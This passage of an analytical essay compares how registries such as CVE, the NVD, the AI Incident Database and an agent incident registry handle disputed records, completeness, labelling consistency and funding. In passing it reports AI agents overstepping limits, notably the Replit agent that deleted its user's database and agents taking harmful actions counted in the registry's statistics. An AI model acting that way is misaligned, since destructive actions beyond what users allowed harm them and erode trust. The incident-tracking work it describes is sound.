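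The rejections before publication are just as hard to interpret. Beardsley attributes them mostly to housekeeping, such as a CNA discovering that it had reserved an identifier for a duplicate. But the same row would also include any identifier left unused because a supplier wrongly decided that a reported flaw was harmless. Objections can also come years after a bug, and the 2025 records had had little time to attract them.

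### The dispute over curl

A well-known example concerns curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainers were later overwhelmed by worthless AI-written reports. One of its options sets how many seconds the program waits before retrying a failed download, and curl converts that number to milliseconds. A large enough number could overflow the space reserved for it, and curl might then retry much too soon. Where that space was 32 bits, only waits longer than about 25 days could cause the overflow. The developers fixed the bug in 2019.

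In August 2023, a CVE record with a 2020 identifier appeared for a bug in curl. MITRE had assigned the identifier, and curl's maintainers learned of it only after publication. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, protested on his blog that this was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. He wanted the identifier withdrawn.

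MITRE kept the identifier and marked the record as disputed. The record now includes the objection that the bug has no direct security impact on users. It also mentions a theoretical danger, described as not especially plausible, that curl could overload another system by retrying too often. The NVD lowered its rating to 3.3.

Stenberg therefore lost on whether the record should exist but largely won on how serious the flaw was. The first result fits the program's preference for assigning an identifier in doubtful cases, so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name. The case also closely resembles the dispute policy's own example of a disputed record, in which a third party claims there is a flaw and a maintainer believes the software works as intended.

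The 9.8 rating probably did more harm than the record's existence, because many companies use such ratings to decide what to patch first. But the NVD is a separate organisation, so an objection to its rating falls outside the CVE procedure. Anyone who wants to correct both the record and the rating has to persuade two institutions.

In January 2024 curl became a CNA, so a CNA of last resort must now confer with the project before publishing a record about curl's products. Joining the program protected curl better than any appeal could, but a volunteer with one small project may not want the paperwork. A company named in an AI incident registry could not reasonably have the same protection, because it would then control the entries about its own accidents.

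### Corrections without an appeals procedure

The AI Incident Database (AIID) tries to avoid disputes through its wording. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to choose titles that won't need replacing each time a lawsuit or a response develops. Besides attaching later reports, editors can choose to add a dated note about an investigation, correction or court ruling.

Careful wording such as "allegedly" protects the database better than it protects those named in its entries. Suppose an entry is titled "Hospital's AI Assistant Allegedly Leaked Patient Records", and a court later finds that no leak occurred. The title is still true, because somebody did make the allegation. A reader who sees only the title in search results won't learn about the ruling unless an editor changes the title.

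Evidence that no AI system was involved would be more serious, because the entry would then fail the database's test for inclusion. The guide recommends an editor's note when AI involvement is in dispute. If the dispute led to the entry's removal, CVE's approach would be worth copying. The identifier would stay on the list, marked and with an explanation, so anyone following a citation to it could find out what had happened.

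WorldCat has no hearings for disputed records and no marks to flag them. In the "replace wars" of 2009, when libraries overwrote each other's changes, the latest edit stood until somebody replaced it. OCLC advises adding a second subject heading rather than replacing a debatable one, which discourages such contests.

This works because a book can have two subject headings without contradiction, and because most of the disagreements were about preferences. An incident entry can also hold two accounts of an event, but the registry must still either count the entry in its total or leave it out.

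### The case of State v. Smith

In December 2026 an AI incident tracker included a court case in which nobody had established that AI was involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a column from the news service newswire.nz, describes the case and the complaint. On 4 December the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent court decisions. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the citations well enough and couldn't explain where they came from, but she stated that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief.

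The court removed the false citations and the arguments based on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine how the citations got into the brief, since lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

The company Axis Intelligence listed the case as one of 48 incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude rulings that identify false citations without establishing where they came from. If this account of the ruling is accurate, the complaint is correct and the case did not belong on the list.

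AI may still have played a part. The lawyer's denial is not independent evidence, and it covers only the writing. A lawyer could write every word herself and still copy a false citation from an AI-generated research summary. The court left open whether AI was involved, and the tracker should have too.

Axis screens documents with a text-matching rule and a check by a language model, which must quote the document exactly. A quotation proves that the words are in the ruling, but a person or program still has to judge whether they support the label. Even an accurate quotation of the denial would have contained the phrase "generative artificial intelligence". Nobody outside Axis knows whether the error came from the rule, the model or an editor, and Axis had not responded when newswire.nz published. The tracker's navigation showed a total of 47 rather than 48, so a correction may already have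 been under way.

An earlier case in the same court shows why registries shouldn't simply accept a denial. In the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, the opposing party attributed many nonexistent or inaccurate citations to generative AI. According to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the lawyer who filed them, Greg Lake, told the justices in February that he had uploaded a working draft by mistake, and denied using AI. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, an entry in another tracker, adds that he blamed sloppy copying from a legal database and a cracked laptop screen.

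The court threw out the appeal on 20 March. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports that the court's opinion called the brief "potentially AI-generated". Lake later admitted using generative AI and called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment", according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. The legal site Divorce.law dates his suspension to 16 April.

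Axis's rule would probably have kept the divorce case out of the tracker in March and let it in after the admission. AIID could have included it in March with the word "allegedly", because the opposing party had made the allegation publicly. Newsroom America mentions no such allegation in *State v. Smith*, so that case would be doubtful for AIID too. Both registries could keep a list of excluded cases to revisit, like the Agent Incident Registry's quarantine.

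Editors can also hedge too much. An entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a man in Arizona who represented himself in a dispute over his mother's estate and cited two nonexistent cases. In the description, he "reportedly" used "purported AI tools", but according to the editor's note below it, the appeals court determined that he had relied on generative AI. The database's own guide allows editors to state a court's finding plainly, and the extra hedges make a question the court has answered look open.

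### Keeping both statements

Wikidata, the free database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, lets editors record a disagreement instead of settling it. If two sources give different populations for a city, editors can enter both figures, each with its source and date. They can also rank each statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. A deprecated statement came from a source, but editors now consider it wrong. Keeping it in the database, often with the reason, discourages people from adding it again in good faith. A simple query returns the preferred statements, or the normal ones if none is preferred.

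The question of whether Lake used AI could look like this by the end of April 2026:

| Who made the statement | Did he use generative AI? | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, in court in February | No | Deprecated |
| The opposing party | Yes | Normal |
| The court, 20 March | Possibly | Normal |
| Lake, in his later admission | Yes | Preferred |

In March, every row then available would have had the normal rank, showing readers that the question was open. It is still open in *State v. Smith*. A tracker built this way could report 47 incidents with established AI involvement and one unresolved case, and researchers could decide which total to use. CVE records already keep conflicting severity ratings this way.

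Somebody still has to choose the ranks under this method, and people who disagree about a fact will often disagree about its rank. The method also keeps false accusations visible. If an opponent falsely accused a lawyer of using AI, marking the accusation as deprecated might not satisfy her, because anyone who searched for her name would still find it. For private people, a registry may need to remove a discredited statement from public view and keep it only in its internal history.

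### Who can reply, and what would show fairness

A company or person named in a record can respond in very different ways:

| Registry | Who can object | Who decides | What readers can see of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Anyone | The CNA, then the bodies above it | An explanation, if the record is marked disputed |
| AIID | Anyone can submit a published reply as a source report | The editors | The full text, if the editors attach it |
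| AIM | No step for objections in the OECD's description of its method | Software | Whatever the news articles include |
| WorldCat | Mainly member libraries | Other libraries and OCLC's staff | Usually nothing |

A company named in AIM, the OECD's automatic monitor, is in the weakest position to dispute its record, because a denial that comes a week after the first news coverage may never appear in the entry.

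AIID's arrangement suits organisations that can publish a statement and expect journalists to quote it. The Arizona litigant, who has no press office, could write to the editors, but readers would see his side only if the editors changed the entry or attached something he had published. A form that published replies beside the entry, under the sender's name, would help people like him. The form should not let anyone remove an entry, because companies that fear lawsuits would have a strong reason to use it that way.

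CVE's dispute procedure offers deadlines, written reasons and several levels of appeal, but outsiders can't judge whether it is fair in practice because they can't tell how often objections succeed or whether suppliers succeed more often than independent researchers. The parties already have to write down their reasons, so the program could publish a log of objections, decisions and response times with little extra work, leaving out vulnerabilities that are still secret.

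Even a complete log would be hard to interpret. If Roots rarely overturned a CNA's decision, the CNAs might be deciding well, or the Roots might be reluctant to contradict them. A registry could find out by removing the names from a sample of closed disputes and asking people unconnected to the cases to decide them again. If suppliers won clearly more often in the original decisions than in the anonymised ones, the procedure probably favours them.

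AIID could run a similar test by giving editors the same complaint under a large company's name and under an unknown person's. Both tests would have to exclude the best-known incidents, because reviewers would recognise them without the names.

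## How complete and accurate a record must be

Many records go undisputed because they contain too little information. A registry can prevent this by publishing a record only when every required field is complete. Alternatively, it can publish a record once there is enough information to identify the event or flaw, and rely on someone to enrich the record later.

Strict requirements leave the contributor, who often knows most, to complete and check the record, but they delay or lose reports from people who know only some of the facts. Looser requirements get the record out quickly, but if nobody enriches it, users have to fill in the gaps themselves. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find out which products a vague vulnerability record covers. One enricher could do this for everyone, while a thousand companies working separately would spend about 167 hours in total.

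### Full and minimal records in WorldCat

WorldCat has long accepted both full and minimal records. A code in each record shows its level of completeness, and OCLC's standards classify every field as mandatory, required if applicable, or optional at that level. A full record for Michael Buckland's *Redesigning Library Services* needs subject headings, while a minimal one can omit them. The minimal record is enough to show which libraries own the book, but a reader searching by subject may not find it.

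OCLC expected other libraries to complete these brief records. A library usually does this when it buys the same item, so a widely held book gets a good record sooner than a pamphlet that one library owns. Software can now enrich records that no cataloguer is using, but a very short original description gives it little information to use.

For years, some of OCLC's codes also combined a record's completeness with how it entered the database. One marked brief records that had arrived in bulk. OCLC has been phasing out its own codes in favour of the standard ones that other library systems use. An AI registry would benefit from recording the two facts separately from the start, because a record collected by software may be more complete than one written by an editor.

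### What a CVE record must contain

The requirements for a CVE record are fairly minimal. Under the current rules of the CVE Program, a record needs an English description, at least one affected product and a public reference. It must also give the type or cause of the flaw, but the August 2026 version of the rules temporarily lets a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) leave this out and add it when it has enough information. A severity score is optional. The CNA may generate the description automatically from the other fields, and according to the rules, the prose matters less as more of the record becomes machine-readable.

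The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* favours stricter requirements, with machine-readable fields that reject any entry in the wrong format. This check would catch a version field that contained only "n/a", but it would miss a supplier's error in listing versions 1 to 3 when version 4 was also vulnerable, because the entry would be correctly formatted.

AI tools may make stricter record requirements easier to meet. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026), participants reported that AI had sped up the drafting of descriptions and reports, but they also complained of false positives, hallucinations and poor submissions. If software can fill in every field convincingly, a complete record is weaker evidence that somebody investigated the flaw.

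### When volume outran enrichment

The low minimum requirements for CVE records worked for years because NIST, the US standards agency, tried to enrich every record in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with severity scores and standardised product names. The product names let scanning software match a flaw to the programs on a company's computers. The CVE Foundation, a nonprofit set up by some CVE Board members, writes that enriching every record became "hopelessly unachievable" after funding trouble in late 2023. In early 2024 the CVE Program began encouraging CNAs to enrich their own records.

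Volume then grew much faster. KIberblick's German article *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for 2026 by 13 November, and that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

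NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to enrich everything. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. That pace is about 3,500 a month, less than a third of the number disclosed in August. NIST changed four things:

- It gives priority to flaws that meet certain criteria. One is inclusion in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and another covers critical software.
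- It moved unenriched records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".
- It no longer routinely gives a flaw its own severity score if the CNA has already supplied one.
- It reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects its own data.

Anyone can ask NIST by email to enrich a particular record, and it will do so as resources allow. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST aims to enrich records of exploited flaws within one business day.

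This is a reasonable way to ration limited effort, since VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. But if a flaw qualifies only because attackers have begun to use it, its product data will arrive after the first attacks. Among exploited flaws, the median delay between publication and exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The critical-software criterion should catch some of these flaws earlier, but not those in less prominent products.

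The change to severity scores will also make it harder for outsiders to notice when a supplier acting as a CNA plays down its own mistakes, because fewer flaws will get a second rating. NIST could compare its ratings with GitHub's only because both had rated the same flaws.

Other organisations can do some of the enrichment. CISA planned in 2025 to spread it across more Authorized Data Publishers. CISA is already one, and records whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether they could automate the attack.

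Those facts can matter more than a score. In June 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to set their repair deadlines by four questions, which KIberblick recommends to other organisations too:

1. Can an attacker reach the affected system from the internet?
2. Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
3. Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
4. Does the attacker gain partial or full control?

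Only the agency can answer the first question. The other three need short factual entries that don't depend on a severity score. A record with those entries, along with the product and the affected versions, could be more useful than a longer one that left any of them out.

### Measuring the quality of records

CISA published a framework for improving CVE data on 22 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, it divides quality into four dimensions:

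| Dimension | Examples of possible measures |
|---|---|
| Program governance | Speed of decisions; conflicts of interest identified and resolved |
| Ecosystem participation | Number and diversity of active CNAs |
| Data infrastructure | Uptime and performance of the program's systems |
| Content of records | Share of records that meet quality criteria; how often records need correcting after publication |

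The framework sets no targets or deadlines, so it is hard to hold anyone to it, although a target would be premature for some of the measures. The share of records that meet quality criteria is meaningless until somebody defines the criteria. Even then, the correction rate is ambiguous, because a low rate could mean that records are accurate or that nobody checks them. A program that promised to reduce corrections might do so by making them harder to request.

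By mid-November, both counts had also passed 96,000 records, the total forecast for the year in Mascellino's article.

The CVE Program's Consumer Working Group has drafted a *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* that bases its measures on the tasks people use CVE records for. The framework's task list has 47 entries, each written as a question. One asks which vulnerabilities apply to a given product or version, and another asks whether an empty search result means that a product has no known flaws or that the CVE list doesn't cover it.

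The CVE Consumer Working Group's *CVE DQAF — Development Process and Validation Gates* describes six steps from a task to an improvement. The group has not yet published measures, but the steps are clear enough to work through with an invented example.

**Step 1: the task.** A hospital uses version 4 of a scheduling program and wants to know which flaws affect it.

Step 2 is to list the facts the hospital needs, which are the product's identity and the exact set of affected versions. The group insists on describing facts at this stage, rather than fields in the current format, so that it can notice facts the format has no place for.

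**Step 3: how those facts can fail.** The versions may be missing, too vague ("older releases") or wrong.

A program calculates the share of a CVE Numbering Authority's (CNA's) records in which every affected product has a version range that software can compare. For example, if a CNA has published 400 records, of which 300 have usable ranges, 60 list the version as "n/a" and 40 give versions only in the prose, it scores 75%.

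In step 5, the group sorts the causes into four categories. If the CNA knew the versions and left them out, the gap is in the data it supplied. If the flaw depends on a combination of settings that the format can't express, the gap is in the design. If an entry such as "n/a" fills the field without conveying anything, the group calls it "garbling". If the supplier has closed and nobody can test the old versions, the cause is outside the program's control.

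An automatic check could reject "n/a" and prompt for a range. The design gap would need a new field, because CNAs could not fix it by trying harder.

This method is clearly better than asking whether records are "good", because different users need different things. But the group requires measures that a program can compute without a person judging individual records, so the 75% shows only that ranges exist. If the true range for one flaw extends to version 4 and the record stops at version 3, the hospital gets no warning and the CNA's score stays the same. A CNA that wanted a better score could enter "all versions" everywhere, which would pass the check and cause false alarms for its customers.

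A small manual audit would fill much of this gap. If engineers tested 50 of the 300 usable ranges, chosen at random, and found 5 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would distinguish a CNA with a few mistakes from one whose ranges were mostly guesses.

### What public sources can say about an AI incident

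The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework sets out what a good record of an AI incident would contain. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a benchmark for reporting across countries and sectors. Only seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory. The table compares the main subjects of the criteria with what someone outside the company can usually find out.

| Subject | What an outsider can usually learn |
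|---|---|
| The event | What happened and roughly when, though sources may disagree on the date |
| The harm | Its type, and often its severity, but sometimes only as an allegation |
| The people affected | How many and who they were in general terms |
| The economic setting | The industry and often the organisation using the system |
| Data and inputs | Very little, apart from prompts that a user has published |
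| The model | The product's name, less often the exact version |
| Task and output | What the system did, in outline |

The first four rows suit a registry that relies on the press. The others often need logs or records that only the developer or the organisation using the system has. Sidhu and colleagues argue that finding the causes of an incident also requires organisational evidence, such as which safeguards the company had documented and who approved a change after the system went into use. News stories rarely include these details.

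Public sources leave gaps in even a carefully researched collection such as the Agent Incident Registry (AIR). Kumar and colleagues wanted to record how much access each agent's tools had, how much money victims lost and whether safeguards had worked, but they left all three out of their statistical analysis because too few sources covered them. Tool access and whether safeguards worked are among the facts an engineer would most want to know after the Replit agent deleted its user's database.

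A registry that made all 29 criteria mandatory would therefore have to turn away most incidents or tempt its editors to guess. Kumar and colleagues instead marked a field as missing if the source did not establish it. An AI registry could usefully go further and distinguish three kinds of blank:

- the sources are silent, so a later report may fill the gap;
- the fact is unknowable, for example because the company has deleted the logs;
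- the field doesn't apply, as when a near miss has no victim.

With an undifferentiated blank, a researcher can't tell whether an incident had no victim or whether nobody has looked for one.

A published record should probably include at least an identifiable event, an approximate date, the AI system's suspected role and a source, since readers otherwise couldn't check it or recognise a duplicate. The working group's method could help decide which of the remaining fields matter most. A hospital choosing an AI assistant needs to know which product was involved in an earlier leak, what kind of organisation was using it and whether the harm actually happened. A regulator looking for patterns may care more about the type of harm and the people affected. The registry could then mark which records are complete enough for each use, as OCLC's codes separate full from minimal records.

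### How consistently people classify records

A completed field is of limited value if another person would have filled it in differently. Trained annotators at the AI Incident Database (AIID) still disagreed after receiving better definitions. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the database offers several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

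Raw agreement can make the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose two people label 100 incidents as "actual harm" or "no actual harm". They agree on 85, and each gives the label "actual harm" to 80. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68 incidents:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Kappa, the measure Allmendinger and colleagues used to test their machine labels, counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of what was possible:

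(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

When one answer is much more common than the other, an agreement rate of 85% can correspond to a kappa of only 0.53, so a registry should report both figures.

Kumar and colleagues report no agreement rate for AIR's labels, and they were right to leave it out. One curator made or settled the first labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records with those labels in view. People tend to accept an answer they have already seen unless it is clearly wrong, so a high agreement rate would have been weak evidence that the reviewer would have chosen the same labels alone. The review could still catch plain mistakes, but it is a weaker test than having two people label separately. A second person could label a random sample of perhaps 100 records without seeing the first answers, which would take much less work than relabelling them all.

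They did record some of the uncertainty by marking 113 records as debatable on what part the AI had played, for example whether an agent had acted or a person had acted on its advice. They then reassigned the debatable cases to make the share of harmful agent actions as low as possible, and then as high as possible. The share was 33% under the original labels and ranged from 27% to 42% after reassignment. This range accounts for only one kind of disagreement, but it gives the reader a better idea of how much that disagreement matters than a single percentage would.

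Vulnerability records have similar problems. The NVD labels each flaw with a type from a standard list called Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels* (2026) audited these labels for flaws in open-source software. Among 2,265 flaws published in 2026, the NVD's label matched the audit's preferred label in 49% of cases, and matched either that label or a defensible equivalent in 78%.

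The share of exact matches has been stable since 2017, but the share of labels that the evidence did not support has risen. It was 10–13% in each year from 2017 to 2020 and 14–19% in each year from 2022 to 2026. The increase coincided with the growth in volume, so overwork is a plausible but unproven cause. The audit's own judgements may also contain errors.

Some types of flaw are much easier to label than others. Exact matches reached 82% for failures to neutralise malicious input, but only 32% for problems with data integrity. A study of input failures could probably use the NVD's labels as they stand, but a study of data integrity would need to check a sample by hand.

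### How rules change the statistics

AIR shows how much a registry's rules can affect its figures, because Kumar and colleagues recalculated the same percentage under several of them. Their main group is the 336 records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself.

| Records counted | Total | With actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 487 | 184 | 38% |
| Agent acted, any kind of system | 380 | 124 | 33% |
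| Generative AI, any role | 441 | 140 | 32% |
| Generative AI and agent acted (main group) | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Main group without its largest source | 261 | 81 | 31% |
| Main group without its ten largest sources | 166 | 67 | 40% |

The second and fourth rows differ by 44 records, which concern autonomous physical machines that don't use generative AI. Of those 44, 43 involved actual harm, probably because people report a physical machine when it causes damage, whereas security researchers publish large numbers of their own test attacks on software agents. Including both kinds of system raises the overall share of records involving actual harm, but doesn't show which kind is more dangerous.

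The last row has a similar cause. Only 14 of the 170 records from the ten largest sources, about 8%, involved actual harm. Removing all 170 leaves a collection with a larger share of press reports and a smaller share of demonstrations. Neither 24% nor 40% measures the true rate of harm, because AIR has no data on how often people use agents without trouble. The two figures do show that including or excluding a few publishers can move a headline number between 24% and 40%.

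This dependence also makes the 24% less precise. A standard calculation, which treats every record as independent, would give a 95% interval of 20% to 29%. But records from the same website tend to resemble each other, so Kumar and colleagues also drew whole websites at random, with replacement, 10,000 times. This widened the interval to between 15% and 38%. Even this may be too narrow, since one research programme can publish on several sites.

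The data can't show whether more independent agents do more harm, because the records don't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of how a case became public. Actual harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants, 24% of those on partly autonomous systems and 54% of those on fully autonomous ones. But the fully autonomous group contains many more records of real attacks and accidents, and the groups with more human control consist largely of demonstrations. Measuring the danger of autonomy would require knowing how many agents of each kind people use and for what.

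Errors in individual fields can also distort findings. In *Cleaning the NVD*, Anwar, Mohaisen and colleagues found inconsistent or missing publication dates, vendor and product names, severity scores and weakness types. They corrected what they could automatically and ran common analyses on both the original and corrected data. Some results changed, including the kind researchers use to describe security trends. Kumar and colleagues cite audits of the NVD as evidence that inconsistent records can alter a study's conclusions.

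Inconsistent vendor names can distort comparisons between companies. Help Net Security's *Fixing vulnerability data quality requires fixing the architecture first* cites research that found naming inconsistencies in 50.18% of the vendor names in the NVD's product data. Suppose the database lists one company under two spellings, with 60 flaws under the first and 50 under the second. A researcher who ranks companies by flaws would place it below a competitor with 80, although it has 110. In the 50.18% figure, each name counts once, however many records use it, so the share of affected records may be quite different.

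Late data can have the same effect as wrong data. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) examined flaws connected with Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities in other organisations' software. On 10 September the NVD had product data for only 71% of the flaws published after the programme expanded in June, and by 28 October it had data for 93%. A researcher counting flaws by company from this data alone would have missed more than a quarter of them in September. The same query seven weeks later would have shown an increase partly because NIST had worked through more of its queue.

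The study avoided most of this problem by also checking the original CVE record for the company's name, the identity of the CNA and links to the company's own security notices. AI incident data needs similar care because its records can also lag behind the facts, as AIID's entry on the Santa Monica crash does. Researchers should, if possible, repeat the main calculation on a later copy of the database before treating a change as a trend.

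## Who owns and pays for the registry

Researchers can check a finding against a later copy of a registry only if someone has paid to keep the registry running. A funder can stop paying or influence which work gets done, and users who can't see the funding terms have to trust the funder to behave well. Ownership matters most when the money runs out, because it determines who may copy the records, use the registry's name and continue its numbering.

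### How CVE nearly lost its funding

The US government alone has funded the CVE list since it began in 1999. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, pays MITRE to run the program. According to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, the contract paid for the CVE website and about a dozen analysts.

On 15 April 2025, a day before the contract expired, MITRE warned the CVE Board. CVE Foundation (2025) described this as notice that the government did not intend to renew the contract, while the Board's minutes mention only "a potential break in service". The danger was credible, since Computer Weekly reported that the government had ended several other MITRE contracts in the preceding weeks.

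The next day CISA announced that it would extend the contract, as Pandagle (2025) reported in *CISA Announces Renewed Funding Contract for MITRE-Backed Program*. The extension lasted 11 months, until March 2026. The Board met on the afternoon of the announcement. According to the CVE Program's minutes, service would continue without interruption, and a CISA representative assured members of support "straight up to the top" of the Department of Homeland Security.

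Also on 16 April, a group of Board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit intended to take over the program. They had spent a year planning it, so their doubts about relying on one government predated the scare. Some Board members had therefore been helping to govern the program while preparing its successor.

Funding was still a top concern among the CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) after the extension, according to the CVE Program's minutes for 28 May, and the Board agreed to send CISA written questions about money and governance. Board members told The Record in September that they had asked for the terms of CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE and received no answer. The contract also covers related work, such as the standard list of weakness types, so outsiders can't work out what CVE itself costs.

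### A secure contract that the Board can't read

In January 2026 the CVE Board learned there would be "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that CVE seemed to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the program had previously competed for leftover money. The article bases its account of the budget change on his understanding and on unnamed sources, but CISA said on the record that the program was fully funded.

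The new contract is secret, like the old one. One Board member asked for it at several meetings, and MITRE refused, citing legal protections. A request under the Freedom of Information Act had also gone unanswered.

This weakens the Board in practice. The Board approves the rules for CNAs, but MITRE builds and runs the systems that apply them. If the Board wanted the software to reject a version field containing only "n/a", it couldn't tell whether MITRE's contract paid for the change or gave MITRE any reason to make it soon. Tod Beardsley, the Board member who counted rejected records, writes on his employer runZero's blog (2026) that he is "desperate for some actual board authority" to direct MITRE on such matters.

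A protected budget line also depends on the agency that holds it. CSO Online noted that CISA had faced cuts and staff reductions and had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had represented CISA on the Board, was leaving.

### Who should be in charge of CVE

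In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, makes the agency's case for public sponsorship. He argues that CISA answers to the American people, while private organisations face conflicts of interest. Software companies may prefer that fewer flaws in their products become public, so a list that depended on their money could come under pressure to record less. Andersen also points out that CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws could not exist without CVE identifiers. The agency therefore needs the list for its own work, which is a better guarantee of continued support than goodwill. CISA has also committed to keeping the data free.

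Andersen's warning about organisations that put "shareholder value" above national security doesn't apply to the CVE Foundation, which is a nonprofit with no shareholders. The concern about company money is still fair, because the Foundation would need large donors, and software makers are obvious candidates.

The Foundation argues that a resource the whole world uses should not depend on one government's budget or priorities. Board members added that contributors outside the US government do most of the work, with volunteers supplying about 90% of the material. The Record's figures for six months of 2025 are consistent with this, since US taxes paid for about 2,264 of nearly 23,500 new records, or 9.6%. But the comparison understates what the government provides because it counts only who wrote the records. All of them go through systems that CISA pays for, so an outage would stop the volunteers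 too.

Some European users doubted that the Foundation would be independent enough. In *RIPE support for CVE foundation*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Surý (2025) questioned whether it was wise to replace one US organisation with another. By March 2026 Allor himself saw less need for a takeover, asking, "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?"

The Institute for Security and Technology goes further and proposes replacing CVE with a Global Vulnerability Catalog. It would keep all existing identifiers and do only the shared job of numbering flaws and publishing a basic record of each. Governments, philanthropies and industry would pay for it, and governments outside the US would help run it. National or regional programmes would handle severity scores, alerts and other services. The US could then keep control of its own catalogue of exploited flaws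 without also controlling the numbering.

Sharing the cost among several funders makes a registry more likely to lose some of its money, but much less likely to lose most of it. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. A registry with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its money. With five equal funders, the chance that at least one leaves is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but the chance of losing more than half the money is only about 0.9%. These figures assume that funders decide independently, but a recession or a political dispute could easily cause several to leave at once. Shared funding also has a free-rider problem, because any government can use the open data without paying, and several may wait for others to pay.

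Congress has considered a fourth option. A House staffer told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, that the law allows CISA to run CVE but doesn't give it the task. An amendment to the annual defence bill would have done so. According to Beardsley, it would have:

- made CISA the operator of the program, where it is now only the sponsor;
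- replaced the present Board of 21 members and three liaisons with one of at most 15;
- let CISA's director appoint the rotating members, after considering outside recommendations, but remove members only for specific causes such as neglect of duty;
- kept any money that Congress provided available until the program had spent it, and allowed foreign contributions.

This would have given the program a firmer legal basis and the Board some real power, but it would also have tied both openly to one government. Beardsley fears that other countries might respond by creating their own numbering systems, although he notes that they cooperate happily with NASA. He acknowledges that he may lose his own seat if the Board shrinks. CISA officials warned Congress against rules too rigid for the program to adapt. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*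 that the House had not selected the amendment for a vote by August. The amendment's prospects this year look poor, because the Senate's bill didn't mention CVE when Beardsley compared the two bills in July.

### One flaw with several numbers

Another list could be started without waiting for Congress. MITRE's terms of use let anyone copy and redistribute CVE records free of charge if the copy carries MITRE's copyright notice. However, the CVE Program's contact page states that CVE is MITRE's trademark. The Foundation could therefore have copied the whole list on the day it was announced, but it would have needed MITRE's agreement to call the copy CVE. It would also have had to persuade hundreds of CNAs to send it their new records.

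Two European projects began to offer alternatives to CVE identifiers in spring 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Union Vulnerability Database, which gives entries its own numbers but relies on CVE identifiers for most of its content. ENISA is also a CVE Root, so it supports the CVE system while building a database that could outlast it. CSO Online's source mentioned talks about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE.

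The other project, GCVE, is a decentralised system started by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg. Each participating organisation receives its own number and then assigns identifiers without requesting blocks of them from a central body. GCVE reserves the number 0 for the existing list, so the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711 becomes GCVE-0-2025-32711. If MITRE's systems stopped, participants could still number new flaws, and only the directory of participants would need a central keeper.

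Two schemes can number the same flaw separately with little harm if somebody records that both numbers refer to it. Otherwise, a hospital's scanner might report the flaw under one number while the supplier's advisory announces the fix under another, and the hospital's staff could conclude that no fix exists. Within CVE, a CNA can reject a redundant identifier because one set of rules covers both identifiers, but nobody has that authority over two independent schemes. The schemes may also count flaws differently, so that one identifier in the first corresponds to two in the second.

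The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE identifiers in advance, which would have kept new flaws under a single numbering system for a while if the central service had failed.

AI registries already lack the shared numbering that CVE's users fear losing. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor, AIM, each give the Hugging Face break-in their own number, and no shared identifier links the entries.

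### Who may reuse the libraries' records

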